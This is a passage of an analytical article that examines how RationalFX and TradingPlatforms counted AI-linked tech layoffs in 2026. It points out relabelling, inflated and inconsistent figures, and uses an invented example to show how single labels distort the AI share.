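| April 2026 | RationalFX | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| Early April 2026 | TradingPlatforms | 38,088 | 80,117 | 47.5% |
| Late April 2026 | TradingPlatforms | 47,088 | 93,038 | 50.6% |
| About June 2026 | TradingPlatforms | 76,979 | 127,998 | 60.1% |
| July 2026 | TradingPlatforms | 90,065 | 160,377 | 56.2% |
| August 2026 | TradingPlatforms | 91,215 | 163,427 | 55.8% |

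The June figures come from HR Tech Feed's *Are AI tech layoffs real?* (2026), and the August ones from ITEdgeNews (2026).

Much of the increase in AI's share of layoffs that the table shows through the spring came from relabelling. Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026), based on the July edition, gives 17,094 AI-linked layoffs at Amazon. The early-April edition can't have counted Amazon's 16,000 layoffs as AI-linked, because the companies it named accounted for all but 859 of its AI-linked layoffs. If TradingPlatforms had still not labelled Amazon's layoffs as AI-linked in July, its share would have been 72,971 out of 160,377, or 45.5%, slightly lower than in April.

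TradingPlatforms probably changed Amazon's label by June, which would explain the jump to 60.1%. Its AI-linked total grew by 13,086 from June to July, too little to include all of Amazon's cuts unless it also removed the AI label from other layoffs.

RationalFX also relabelled some of Meta's layoffs. In late April it linked 8,900 of Meta's 10,400 cuts to AI, and in July it linked all 10,400. The difference of 1,500 matches the January layoffs at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division. Its full-year release for 2025 had presented those layoffs as a continuation of the trend towards AI-driven cuts, but its February total of 1,430 was too small to include them.

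The July edition also lists 15,000 AI-linked layoffs at Cognizant, although the Indian press had reported just over 4,000. With 4,000 instead of 15,000, the July share would be 52.9%. With that change and Amazon's layoffs no longer labelled as AI-linked, it would be 41.5%.

The country figures are no more reliable. According to Compare the Cloud, American companies accounted for 51,076 of the AI-linked layoffs in July, but the layoffs at Oracle, Amazon and Meta alone add up to 53,248. The Story Thailand, a business news site, caught a similar mistake in an earlier release, which gave 65,357 AI-related layoffs in the United States but only 39,088 worldwide. Its editors left out the American number and explained why in a note, while the Oman Observer printed the number.

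In July, TradingPlatforms' analyst Stanislava Savisheva called AI "the default explanation for workforce reductions" and said that many of the layoffs were business decisions, not a direct result of AI replacing people. In August, Savisheva pointed to rising share prices at Cisco, Monday.com and ServiceNow after cuts that the companies had presented as part of an AI strategy. If these gains encourage more employers to cite AI, the AI share in a tally of stated reasons will rise even if AI's real effect stays the same.

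### One label for a whole layoff

RationalFX usually gave a whole round of layoffs one label, even when the employer had several reasons. An invented example with three companies shows the effect on the AI share.

Company A dismisses 1,000 people. A chatbot now does the work of 200 of them, 300 worked at an office that is closing, and 500 worked on a product that lost money. The company mentions all of this in its memo, so a tally counts all 1,000 layoffs as AI-linked. Company B also dismisses 1,000 people and cites only "efficiency", though software had taken over the work of 150. Company C lays off nobody, but it has bought the same chatbot as Company A and decides not to fill 250 vacancies.

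| Company | Layoffs | AI-linked in the tally | Jobs AI eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 150 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

The tally puts the AI share at 50%, but AI accounts for 350 of the 2,000 layoffs, or 17.5%. The tally also leaves out 400 of the 600 jobs that AI eliminated, because they were at companies B and C.

The two kinds of error can cancel out in the AI share, but only if they are equal in size, which is a fairly demanding condition. RationalFX labelled 37,638 layoffs AI and left 40,919 unlabelled. If AI accounted for only half of the labelled layoffs, RationalFX would have wrongly included 18,819, and its AI total would be right only if AI also accounted for 46% of the unlabelled ones.

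The 46% figure is very hard to believe if it counts only people AI replaced, because the unlabelled layoffs include 1,900 at Ericsson, which faced slow growth in 5G networks, and 2,000 at ams OSRAM, which had weak demand for some of its chips. If cuts made to pay for AI also count, 46% is possible, because Amazon alone accounts for 39% of the unlabelled layoffs.

Salesforce, which sells business software, is one real case like Company B. It cut roughly 1,000 jobs in early 2026. According to African Eye Report, TradingPlatforms wrote that the cuts were in customer support and sales-related teams and came as the company brought more AI automation into its work with clients. That is a better reason for an AI label than RationalFX gave for eBay. But Salesforce's cuts don't fit into the AI-linked total in either publisher's April edition, unless the true number was a little below 1,000. Adding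 1,000 to RationalFX's AI-linked total would raise the AI share to 49.2%.

When Meta announced 8,000 layoffs in April, it also froze 6,000 open roles as it moved money into AI infrastructure. TradingPlatforms counted the 8,000 layoffs as AI-linked but left out the 6,000 roles because nobody had held them. If Meta had filled those roles first and then laid off 14,000 people, its workforce would have ended up the same size, but TradingPlatforms would have counted 6,000 more AI-linked layoffs.
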